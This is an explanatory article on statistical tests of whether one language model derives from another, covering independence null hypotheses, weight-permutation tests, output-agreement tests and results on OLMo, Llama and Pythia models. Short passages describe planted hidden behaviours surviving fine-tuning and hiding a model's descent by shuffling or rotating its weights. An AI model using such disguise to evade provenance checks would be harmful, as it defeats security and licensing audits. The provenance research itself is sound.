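# What "independently trained" means when testing whether one AI model derives from another

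## What a lineage test asks, and five meanings of "independent"

A lineage test uses the weights or outputs of two trained neural networks to decide whether one derives from the other, or both from a common source. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds to an input. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name.

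Most testers start by assuming that the two models were "independently trained". They work out how similar two such models would be, then look for a similarity too strong to fit that assumption. The result depends on what "independently trained" means, and researchers use the phrase loosely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), for example, applies it to sets of ten models that share an architecture, training data and training procedure and differ only in random seed. Someone settling a copyright dispute might expect independently trained models to have less in common.

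### How a language model comes to be

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Before training, its weights are random numbers, called the initialisation. A computer usually generates them from a single number, the seed, so two networks of the same shape start with the same weights if they use the same code and seed.

In pretraining, the next step, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. Developers normally shuffle the text first, so its order is another random choice. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, all with the same code and the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents. Only the seeds for the starting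 weights and the make-up of the batches differed. Accuracy was similar across runs, but on individual multiple-choice questions the runs agreed only moderately with a reference run, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The recipe and the data therefore determine much about a model but not everything, and many lineage tests rely on the differences that the random choices produce.

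Pretraining produces a base model, which anyone with the weights can train further (fine-tune) for a particular purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the 32-billion-weight version on 5.5 trillion tokens, then ran two further training runs in parallel on 100 billion tokens each, with extra mathematics and code, and merged the results. The model then had a short stage of training on long documents, followed by post-training, in which it learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally went through reinforcement learning. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days went on the base model, and a company that starts from someone else's base model can skip that part.

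Merging means combining the corresponding weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and it works best when the models all descend from one base model. Pruning removes layers or units from a network and is usually followed by more training to recover lost performance. In distillation, a new model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can start from its own random weights, so it may behave like its teacher without inheriting any of the teacher's weights.

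### Why people test lineage, and what they have to work with

Licences are one reason to test a model's lineage. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4, allow people to modify the models but require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the same use restrictions. A company that presents a modified Gemma as its own work escapes that duty unless somebody can show where the model came from.

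Other disputes concern credit or ownership. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer found Kimi's name in an internal identifier within hours, and Cursor confirmed the connection. Moonshot had authorised the use, so the complaint was about disclosure. No such identifier was available in the dispute over whether Huawei built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

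Security teams have a more practical motive. If a base model has a flaw, they need to find the models derived from it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) adds that incident responders who don't know a model's lineage cannot tell whether a fault arose in the model itself, in its parent or in a later round of fine-tuning. Models can inherit such problems. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which deliberately planted hidden behaviours survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially constructed ones passed from teacher to student.

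Documentation seldom settles whether one model derives from another. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosts nearly three million models, but that its field for naming a parent is optional and nobody verifies the entries. An earlier survey they cite found no recorded parentage for more than 60% of the models.

A tester's options depend on access. A tester with both sets of weights can compare them directly. A commercial chat service usually gives only answers to prompts, sometimes with the probability that the model assigned to each token. Testers often have more access to one model than the other. *Stemma* (2026), for example, assumes a tester who can read the source model's token probabilities but gets only text from the suspect. In the worst case, the tester has no model to query, only text that a model may have written, such as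 a social media account's posts.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that a test assumes until the data make it implausible. Suppose a tester thinks one model (the suspect) may derive from another (the candidate parent). She picks a control model that she believes is unrelated to the suspect. She then draws prompts at random and keeps the first twenty on which the parent and the control choose different next words and the suspect's choice matches one of them. Her null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the parent than to the control. If so, the suspect will match the parent at most half the time, on average, and she can treat the twenty prompts as twenty tosses of a fair coin.

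The suspect agrees with the parent on 16 of the 20. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in about 0.6% of 20-toss series, so the p-value is about 0.006. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the suspect wasn't derived from the parent. To calculate that probability, she would also need to know how common derived models are among the ones she tests, and how often a derived model gets such a score.

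To turn p-values into decisions, she needs a cut-off, conventionally 5%. With twenty prompts, she rejects the null at 15 or more heads, because 14 or more come up 5.8% of the time when the null is true. Her false positive rate, the chance of rejecting a true null, is then at most 2.1%. A tester who compares one suspect with a hundred unrelated candidates at a 5% false positive rate should expect about five false positives unless she tightens the cut-off.

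Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when the null is false. Suppose the suspect is a child of the candidate parent, but its makers have trained it so heavily that it agrees with the parent on only 60% of these prompts. With 20 prompts, it will reach the 15 matches needed to reject the null in only about 13% of tests. With 200 prompts, the power rises to about 86%.

A failure to reject is therefore no proof of independence. On average, that disguised child scores 12 out of 20, and a fair coin does at least that well a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). A lack of documented descent doesn't prove independence either. Chang and her co-workers used Google and Meta models with no documented descent from Qwen as a comparison group, but declined to call them verified as independent because an undisclosed link may still exist.

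A rejection is evidence only against the null hypothesis being tested. A score of 16 is strong evidence that the suspect is closer to the parent than to the control. But the suspect could be closer without any copying, for example if it and the "parent" had both trained on medical textbooks and the control on newspapers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, reporting on allegations of distillation in October 2026, likewise notes that similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained on another's responses. The test may also leave the direction of descent open. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that testing against control models links two models without showing which came first.

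The two errors also have different consequences. The networking company Cisco has published definitions for model provenance that count doubtful pairs as independent by default. Cisco reasons that a false positive leads directly to a licensing accusation or a security alert, whereas manual review or a licensing audit may still catch a derivative that the test missed. That default suits a company making accusations, but someone looking for descendants of a poisoned model might well want the opposite.

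### Five null hypotheses

The *nothing-shared null* is the most demanding. It requires that the two models share no starting weights, training data, base model or outputs. Few pairs of large language models can satisfy it, because developers draw on the same public web. Even Olmo 3, whose team built new datasets at every stage, was pretrained largely on the same types of sources as other open models. If the null is false for nearly every pair, it is unclear what a test adds by rejecting it.

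Under the *separate-initialisation null*, the two models started from separately drawn random weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write it as H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' final weights and ⊥ means statistical independence, so knowing one model's weights does not help to predict the other's. They count only the starting weights as random and treat everything else, including the choice and order of the data, as a fixed part of the procedure. Two models can therefore be independent even if they train on identical text or one trains on the other's outputs.

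The *training-run null* holds when the suspect is statistically independent of the random choices made in one particular training run, especially the order of the shuffled examples. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) write this as α ⊥ β, where α is the record of the run and β is the suspect model or a text. The null can hold even if the suspect trained on every document in that run, as long as nothing in how the suspect was made depended on the shuffled order.

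Under the *control-similarity null*, the suspect resembles the candidate parent no more than it resembles the control models. This null concerns how alike the models are, not how they came about. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure resemblance as the share of prompts on which two models produce the same next token. Their null for each control i is μ ≤ μᵢ, where μ is the suspect's agreement with the parent and μᵢ is its agreement with that control. They conclude that the suspect derives from the parent only if they reject the null for every control. The meaning of a rejection therefore depends on who chose the controls and how.

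Licences and terms of service come closest to the *not-built-from null*, which states that nobody used the candidate parent's weights or outputs to make the suspect. Google's broad terms for Gemma count as a derivative any model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", including by distillation. That wording would seem to exclude a model whose developer trains on some Gemma-written web pages by accident. A draft licence clause on the Open Source Initiative's review list, *Output derivatives clause*, however, leaves distilled models out of its "Derivative Materials" and gives them a separate name. Cisco counts formal distillation as derivation, but not training on another model's synthetic text alone.

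### One pair, several answers

Suppose two companies, Larkfield and Orrin, each train a language model on the same public web crawl. Each draws its own random starting weights, shuffles the crawl separately and trains without contact with the other.

The two models are not independent under the nothing-shared null, because they were trained on the same crawl. They are independent under the separate-initialisation null, and also under the training-run null, because the order in which Larkfield shuffled its documents had no effect on Orrin's model. Orrin did not use Larkfield's weights or outputs, so the not-built-from null holds as well. Under control similarity, the answer depends on the controls. The pair will probably look ordinary compared with controls trained on the same crawl, but Orrin's model may look much closer to Larkfield's than to any controls trained mostly on Chinese text or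 computer code.

Suppose instead that Orrin downloads its crawl a year later, when the web holds thousands of pages that people wrote with Larkfield's chatbot. Orrin's model has then trained on some of Larkfield's outputs, though nobody intended it. Read literally, the not-built-from null is now false, but it arguably still holds on a reading like Google's, which includes a condition about purpose. One reviewer could defensibly label this pair "related" and another "independent", which is the problem Cisco complains about.

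### Seven ways for two models to be connected

Real pairs of models overlap in more ways than Larkfield's and Orrin's do. Twin runs share a recipe and data but differ in their random starting weights and data order, like the repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied. Other pairs share only part of their data, for instance when one developer removes duplicate documents and another does not.

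A developer can also replay a data order exactly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a replay for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model. The experimenters started from the institute's own checkpoint and repeated the 23,852 updates of the second training stage in their original order, changing only the documents they swapped in. The institute had released three versions of that stage, each with a different seed, so there are both replayed and reshuffled runs of the same model.

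Two models fine-tuned separately from one base are siblings, and neither derives from the other. Models can also share a random seed, and therefore their starting weights, without sharing a parent. In distillation, a student model is trained on text that a teacher model generates. In the simplest case, parent and child, one developer takes another's trained weights and continues training them, as Cursor did with Kimi.

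| Relationship | Starting weights | Training data | What one takes from a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin runs | Drawn separately | Same, in a different order | Nothing |
| Overlapping data | Usually drawn separately | Partly the same | Nothing |
| Replayed data order | Same or different | Same, in the same order | Nothing, unless the replay starts from a checkpoint |
| Common base | One base model's trained weights, for both | Different after the base | Both take the base's weights |
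| Same seed | Identical random numbers | Same or different | Nothing |
| Distillation | Often drawn separately | The student's includes the teacher's outputs | The student takes the teacher's outputs |
| Parent and child | The child starts from the parent's trained weights | Usually new data for the child | The child takes the parent's weights |

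## Two OLMo models trained on the same data from different random starts

Two models trained with the same recipe on the same data are a hard case for a lineage test because they resemble each other closely, even though neither derives from the other. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the separate-initialisation null, trained such a pair to check their own tests. Both models have the architecture of OLMo 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, and were trained on an open text collection called Dolma. The second run used different random starting weights and a different data order. By their definition the two models are independent, so a valid test should link them no more often than chance allows.

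### What counts as random

The null hypothesis, H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, concerns the two models' final weights. Each set of final weights is the result of applying a learning algorithm A to some starting weights θ⁰:

θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰), θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰)

A includes the training data and its order, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), and the random numbers that the computer draws during training. A is a fixed function, so the same starting weights always give the same finished model.

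Shared data cannot make two models dependent. Suppose two people in separate rooms each roll a die and look up their number in the same printed table. If most rows hold the same answer, the two people will often report the same thing. But someone who already has the table learns nothing about the second person's roll from hearing the first person's answer. The training data is part of the table, and the starting weights are the rolls. Two models can be very similar because they went through the same training process A, and still be independent because their starting weights were unrelated.

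Fine-tuning is different, because the child's starting weights are the parent's finished ones: θ₂ = A(θ₁).

A tester who finds two models similar therefore needs to know how similar they would have been with separate starts and everything else unchanged. She could retrain θ₁ many times from new starting weights and compare each result with θ₂, but this would be too expensive for a large model. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetry of neural networks to get a substitute for those reruns with very little computation.

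### Relabelling the hidden units

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block contains a layer of hidden units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in every block. In the common gated design, the layer computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the input, G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. Row 5 of G, row 5 of U and column 5 of D all belong to unit 5.

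Swapping units 5 and 9 by exchanging their rows and columns changes the file of weights. The layer still gives the same output for every input, because D adds up the units' contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter.

The usual ways of generating starting weights treat all units alike, so relabelling the units gives a set of starting weights exactly as probable as the original. This property is called invariance. If θ⁰ has distribution P, then so does π(θ⁰) for every relabelling π.

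Training preserves the symmetry. One step of plain gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error, ∇L(θ) lists how the error changes with each weight, and η is the step size. Relabelling the units rearranges the entries of that list in the same way, so

π(θ) − η∇L(π(θ)) = π(θ − η∇L(θ))

The same holds for every later step. It also holds for Adam, the most common optimiser, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight. So relabelling the units before training gives the same finished model as relabelling them afterwards, a property called equivariance: A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)). A developer could break this by giving unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2, but has no obvious reason to.

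Together, the two properties mean that a relabelled copy of θ₁ is the model that training would have produced from a different and equally probable set of starting weights. The tester makes one by shuffling rows and columns in a file. Her test then has four steps:

1. Choose a measure φ of how similar two models are, such as the distance between their weights, position by position, with a minus sign in front.
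2. Compute φ(θ₁, θ₂) for the real pair.
3. Draw T random relabellings and compute φ(π(θ₁), θ₂) for each.
4. Set p = (1 + the number of copies at least as similar to θ₂ as the original) / (T + 1).

If θ₂ is a fine-tuned version of θ₁, its unit 5 is an altered version of θ₁'s unit 5. The original labelling matches up the units of the two models and the shuffled ones don't, so the real pair should score highest. With 99 shuffled copies, that gives p = 0.01. If θ₂ started separately, its unit 5 has no particular relation to θ₁'s unit 5, and the original labelling scores no higher on average than a shuffled one.

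The proof that this p-value is exact (Theorem 1 of the paper) is short. By invariance and equivariance, θ₁ has the same distribution as a randomly relabelled version of itself. So θ₁ and its T copies amount to T + 1 random labellings of one model, and no statistical feature marks out the original. Statisticians call such a set exchangeable. Under the null, θ₂ is independent of θ₁, so comparing every member of the set with θ₂ gives none of them an advantage. The real pair's similarity is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to T + 1, with ties broken at random, and p is equally likely to be 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1) and so on up to 1. A tester who rejects at p ≤ 0.05 will wrongly reject at most 5% of the time. (The algorithm as printed ends with a subtraction that would give zero for the top rank. The formula in step 4 matches the theorem.)

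The proof assumes nothing about what either model was trained on. It also requires nothing of θ₂, so a developer who knows how she trained θ₁ can test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger. She needs no control models, since the relabelled copies of θ₁ provide the baseline. The choice of φ affects only the test's power. Earlier researchers had found weight distance unreliable because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones, but Zhu and colleagues found that ranking the distance against relabelled copies separated related from unrelated pairs in all their Llama-style models.

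### A layer with four hidden units

Recomputing a distance thousands of times is slow, and T copies can never give a p-value below 1/(T + 1). The group's main tests use a faster method that relies on the same symmetry. It compares every unit of one model with every unit of the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. An algorithm then pairs the units off, one to one, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. The last step checks whether units tend to pair with the unit in the same position, using Spearman's rank correlation:

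r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. If every unit has the same position as its partner, r is 1.

The units in a four-unit layer can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Suppose that in model A, unit 1 responds mostly to dates, unit 2 to brackets, unit 3 to French words and unit 4 to people's names. Model B starts from separate random weights, trains on the same text and learns the same four jobs, but in positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The differences in position are 2, −1, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 10. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of positions is therefore r = 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0.

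Relabeling A in all 24 ways produces each possible pairing with B exactly once, so under the null all 24 are equally likely. Thirteen of them have an r of 0 or more, so p = 13/24, or about 0.54. Model C, fine-tuned from A, still has dates in position 1, brackets in position 2 and so on. Its r is 1, and only one of the 24 pairings has an r that high, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04.

Model B has learned everything that A has, but the test finds no link between them. The shared text can influence which functions the units learn, but it can't make unit 3 more likely than unit 1 to handle dates. Real twin runs won't divide functions among units this neatly, but the argument doesn't depend on how similar the two models become.

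A test on four units has little power. If fine-tuning blurred C enough to swap the partners of units 3 and 4, r would fall to 0.8 and p would rise to 4/24, or 0.17. In a layer with 14,336 units, by contrast, a correlation of only 0.1 has a p-value of around 10⁻³³. For layers of that size, the group calculates t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and gets the p-value from Student's t-distribution instead of counting pairings. This approximation would be poor for four units but is very good for thousands.

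Each layer yields its own p-value. Since someone can relabel one layer without touching the others, the pairings in different layers are independent under the null, and Fisher's method can combine the p-values. It adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. For L layers, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom if the null is true. For example, a p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence, but 32 layers with that p-value combine to a p-value of about one in 60 million.

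Zhu and colleagues apply this method in two ways. Weight matching compares the rows of U, and activation matching compares the units' outputs when both models process the same token sequences.

### Three ways to lose the exact test

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If those choices are part of a fixed A, training no longer treats all units alike, and equivariance fails. The proof can be repaired by counting the choices as random too, provided that every unit has the same chance of being switched off. The null hypothesis then requires θ₂ to be independent of both θ₁'s starting weights and its dropout choices. The problem seldom arises, because developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

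Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. Anyone who has fine-tuned θ₁ can shuffle the hidden units before publishing the result. The model's answers don't change, but its units no longer line up with those of θ₁, so the exact test fails to detect the relationship. More elaborate disguises work too. When the group rotated and rescaled the weights of Llama 2 7B without changing its outputs, weight matching against the original gave p = 0.517. Disguising θ₂ can therefore hide that it was derived from θ₁, but it cannot make an independently trained model look derived.

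The exact test also requires the two models to have the same shape. It can't match 14,336 units with 8,192, so it can't be used on many pruned models.

### Matching units without using their positions

For these cases Zhu and colleagues built a second, robust test that ignores where a unit sits. A gated unit has two sets of input weights, one in G (the gate) and one in U. The group runs both models on the same passages of Wikipedia text and records the values each unit computes from each set. They pair the two models' units once by gate values and again by U values, then use Spearman's correlation to measure whether the two pairings agree. If θ₂ descends from θ₁, each unit should be paired with its true counterpart both times. Shuffling the units moves a unit's gate and U values together, so it does not affect the agreement.

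The method handles layers of different widths by padding the smaller one with zeros. For older designs without gates, such as GPT-2, the group trains a small gated layer to imitate each original layer and compares the imitations. The tester can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of the other to find out which parts of a model somebody reused.

Because of this flexibility, the exact test's proof doesn't carry over to the robust test. The proof relies on positions being arbitrary, and the robust test doesn't use positions. In the four-unit example, suppose that B's units match A's in both their gate and their U values. Both pairings would then be 3, 1, 4, 2, and the robust p-value would be 1/24, the same as for the fine-tuned model C. Two models that learned the same features from the same text could therefore trigger the robust test without sharing any weights. Experiments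 are needed to find out whether this happens.

The main evidence that they don't comes from 21 Llama-style models, which form 210 pairs. Across the 141 independent pairs, the robust value was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be. For all 69 related pairs, it was at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest positive number that a computer normally stores at full precision. The 141 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because the 21 models belong to six families, each with its own base model, so the pairs represent only 15 combinations of separately trained bases. Those bases also came from different projects, and most were probably trained on different data.

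Another of the group's experiments raises doubt about what the robust test detects. To imitate a determined cheat, they replaced the gated layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B one at a time. Each replacement had twice as many units, started from new random weights, and learned to reproduce the original layer's outputs. The robust test still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2, with values of about 10⁻²⁶ or smaller. The group rightly counts this as a success against cheating. But they also count a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, and each new layer was distilled in the same way on a smaller scale. The new layers had inherited no weights, so the test was responding to what they had learned to do. A tiny value from the robust test is therefore weaker evidence of shared weights than a tiny value from the exact test.

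### What the tests found on the OLMo runs

The group saved both OLMo models at four points in training and ran all their tests on each pair of checkpoints. The p-values should not be systematically small.

| Training tokens | Weight distance, 99 copies (exact) | Weight matching (exact) | Activation matching (exact) | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
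| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

The twelve exact values range from 0.06 to 0.93, so none falls below the usual 5% cut-off. The theorem already guarantees this behaviour on average, so these columns mostly check that the code works and that real training meets the assumptions. The robust column matters more because it relies on the experiment instead of a proof.

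The robust test gives a p-value of 0.027 on the final checkpoints, so an auditor who ran only that test with a 5% cut-off would have declared the two models related. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their statistics produced no false positives, which is true at a 1% cut-off but not at 5%.

One low value among several is not alarming in itself. If all 16 numbers in the table were independent, at least one would be 0.027 or lower about 35% of the time. For the four robust values alone, the figure would be about 10%. But those four come from one pair of models at successive stages, so they are not really independent. If they always moved together, the chance would be 2.7%, so the true chance lies between 2.7% and about 10%. The group also reports a robust value of 0.049 for Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained from separate starts. Among 141 independent pairs, about seven should fall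 below 0.05 by chance.

The robust values fall at every checkpoint, from 0.809 to 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Four independent random numbers come out in descending order only once in 24 times. The order could still be luck, but a steady fall would also be expected if two models trained on the same text gradually developed matching units. One pair of models is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

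The runs are also short. Their 18 billion tokens are less than 1% of the roughly two trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. The length makes no difference to the exact tests, because the theorem holds after any number of training steps. The theorem doesn't cover the robust test, and these runs don't show what its value would be after another trillion tokens.

The effect of shared data may not grow steadily during training. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how much the most likely next words overlapped between two Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same text. The overlap score was 0.25 after 0.7% of training, peaked at 0.43 after 5.6%, and fell to 0.34 by the end. Pythia's full training run covered about 300 billion tokens, so the peak came at roughly 17 billion, close to where the OLMo runs stopped. The comparison is rough because *TokenPrint* measured outputs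 rather than hidden units, and the OLMo models are bigger and were trained on different text. Still, it suggests that 18 billion tokens is enough for shared data to leave a strong mark, even though a finished model trains on far more.

### Twin runs as a yardstick for other tests

Most lineage tests are not based on a theorem. They compute a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Twin runs help set that threshold because they show how much similarity the same data and recipe can produce without copying.

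The OLMo pair shows why outputs need such a yardstick. The group also measured how far apart the two models' next-word predictions were, on a logarithmic scale where lower means more alike. At 18 billion tokens, the two OLMo models scored −11.03. CodeLlama 7B, which Meta made by further training Llama 2 7B, scored −10.62 against its parent. By this measure, two models that share no weights were more alike than a parent and its child, though the comparison is loose because the pairs come from different model families.

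Wu and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest just before its final layers, then subtracted the overlap that two models show on mismatched prompts. The remaining overlap averaged 0.17 for pairs with no documented relationship. DeepSeek had built three of the models by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model, and these averaged 0.33 with the models they were built from. Three pairs of Pythia models with the same training data but no shared weights averaged 0.35.

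A tester who had calibrated this score only on fine-tuned models and unrelated ones might have put the cut-off at 0.25, halfway between the two averages, and would then have called the average same-data pair derived. A cut-off above 0.35 would no longer flag the Pythia pairs, but it would also miss the typical DeepSeek pair. Lighter fine-tuning is easier to detect. Before the subtraction, Qwen2.5 32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81, against 0.48 for the same-data pairs. The models in each Pythia pair differ in size, and models that differ only in their random start might well score higher.

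Some kinds of behaviour don't have this problem. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared which of about 3,200 prompts designed to get round safety training succeeded against different models. The average correlation was 0.984 between models from one pretraining run, 0.811 between twin runs and 0.779 between models trained on different data. On that measure, shared data adds little to the correlation, and a cut-off of 0.9 would fall well between the averages for models from one pretraining run and for twin runs.

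The base models in that study could also help with the doubt about the robust test. They come from 75 pretraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, three for each of 25 data recipes, and use Llama-style blocks with gated layers. That gives 75 pairs of twins, each with more than five times as much training as the OLMo pair. If the robust value drifts downwards as twins train, the drift should appear in these pairs.

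### What a rejection shows

The nothing-shared null is false for almost any pair of models, but the separate-initialisation null is hard to reject for innocent reasons such as shared training text. If θ₁'s training treated its units alike and the exact test gives a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰, some of the weights almost certainly have a common origin, because neither shared text nor luck is a plausible explanation.

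The definition therefore suits accusations that someone took a model's weights, but it is a poor fit for complaints about data. If Orrin had stolen Larkfield's cleaned training corpus and trained on it from a fresh start, the two models would still be independent in this sense, and a high p-value would not show that Orrin was innocent of the theft. The same applies to a company that trained its own network on a rival's answers.

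Rejecting the null also doesn't show whether θ₂ comes from θ₁, θ₁ comes from θ₂, or both come from a third model that neither developer has mentioned. Zhu and colleagues leave distinguishing a common ancestor from a parent to future work. Two developers who run the same code with the same default seed also begin with identical weights, so the null is false even if neither ever saw the other's trained model. This matters in practice because starting weights leave lasting traces. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) could tell apart models whose training differed only in the seed. Investigators who reject the null still need training records, release dates or other evidence to show whether anyone copied a trained model.

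## Pythia 1.4B and its deduplicated version: when shared data looks like descent

The exact test on hidden units needs both models' weights. A tester who can only send prompts to a model has to rely on its answers, which depend on everything that shaped the model, including its training data. Nikolić and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind. Kuditipudi and colleagues then found that it would link Pythia 1.4B to a version trained on deduplicated data, although neither model derives from the other.

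### Counting matching words

The tester sends the same T prompts to the suspect g, the candidate parent f and a set of m control models. The prompts are openings of sentences, five to twenty words long, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Nikolić and colleagues avoid openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. Each model answers with its most probable next token. The null hypothesis for each control is μ ≤ μᵢ, where μ is again the suspect's rate of agreement with the candidate parent and μᵢ its rate of agreement with control i. The tester checks it with a z-test, which in its standard form divides the gap between two shares by the gap's standard error:

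z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T)

Here p̄ is the average of the two shares. If the suspect matches the candidate parent on 50% of 1,000 prompts and a control on 45%, z is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.013.

Ten controls give ten p-values, so the tester uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to tighten the cut-offs. She sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which she compares with 0.05. She concludes that g derives from f only if every p-value passes. The control that agrees most with the suspect has the largest p-value, so the conclusion usually depends on it.

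A second version of the test covers cases where nobody has named a parent. The tester pools the candidates and controls, finds the model that agrees most with the suspect, and checks whether it beats all the others. If that model is a control, she reports no parent.

Both versions test the control-similarity null. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls that match the parent's purpose, for example other French coding models if the parent writes code from French instructions. They also want controls that other developers built independently, with different training data, architectures or methods. These controls show how often the suspect agrees with models that have little in common with it. Anything extra that the suspect shares with the candidate parent, whether a base model or just a text collection, can raise μ above that level. With unrelated controls, the test therefore behaves much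 like a test of the nothing-shared null.

### Results on public models

The group tried the test on two benchmarks with more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 10 popular pretrained models with one to four billion weights and 100 fine-tuned descendants. Bench-B has smaller models, with 57 pretrained ones, 383 descendants and 148 with no known parent. The controls for each benchmark were all of its pretrained models.

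Precision is the share of the test's "derived" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true descendants that it finds. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. With fewer prompts, the results were:

| Prompts per model | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
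| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Later groups have reproduced the good results under similar conditions. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues ran the test on 176 models from 16 families. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 89% recall on Bench-A. It attributes the misses to comparing the suspect with one control at a time, which makes weak traces of descent hard to separate from the controls.

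The test's accuracy depends on how the prompts are formatted. *Stemma* measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text. It fell to 0.556, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, when each model received prompts in its recommended format, which meant that in many pairs one model got plain text and the other got chat formatting.

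Most of the unrelated pairs behind these figures are easy to recognise as unrelated. The *Witness Overlap* experiment paired each descendant with base models from other families. Nikolić and colleagues' own test with a named parent reached nearly 100% precision, but they picked the false parents at random. An accuser would instead name a model that the suspect already resembles, and the resemblance may come from shared data. *Stemma*'s benchmark is somewhat harder, because it includes three groups of Qwen-based models with similar architectures and training recipes but separate origins. The AUC of 0.988 on that benchmark counts in the test's favour.

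### Why more prompts led to more false accusations

Precision fell on both benchmarks as the number of prompts rose. Based on the published shares, increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 on Bench-B raised wrong verdicts from about 11 to 26 and correct verdicts from about 214 to 295, so about 15 of the 96 additional verdicts were wrong.

More data should not have this effect when the null hypothesis is true, because the false positive rate would stay at or below 5% however many prompts the tester used. But that limit applies only when the suspect is no closer to the candidate than to the controls, and two models with separate histories almost never agree with a third to exactly the same degree.

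Suppose a suspect agrees with an unrelated candidate on 35% of all possible prompts and with its nearest control on 33%, because the suspect and the candidate both trained on more news articles. A z-test at the 5% level would reject μ ≤ μᵢ about 16% of the time with 500 prompts, 38% with 2,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each rejection is correct, since the suspect is closer to the candidate than to the control, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate. Nikolić and colleagues explain their falling precision in the same way. A test with few prompts detects only strong similarities, which usually come from descent, while a test with many also detects weak ones, which may have other causes.

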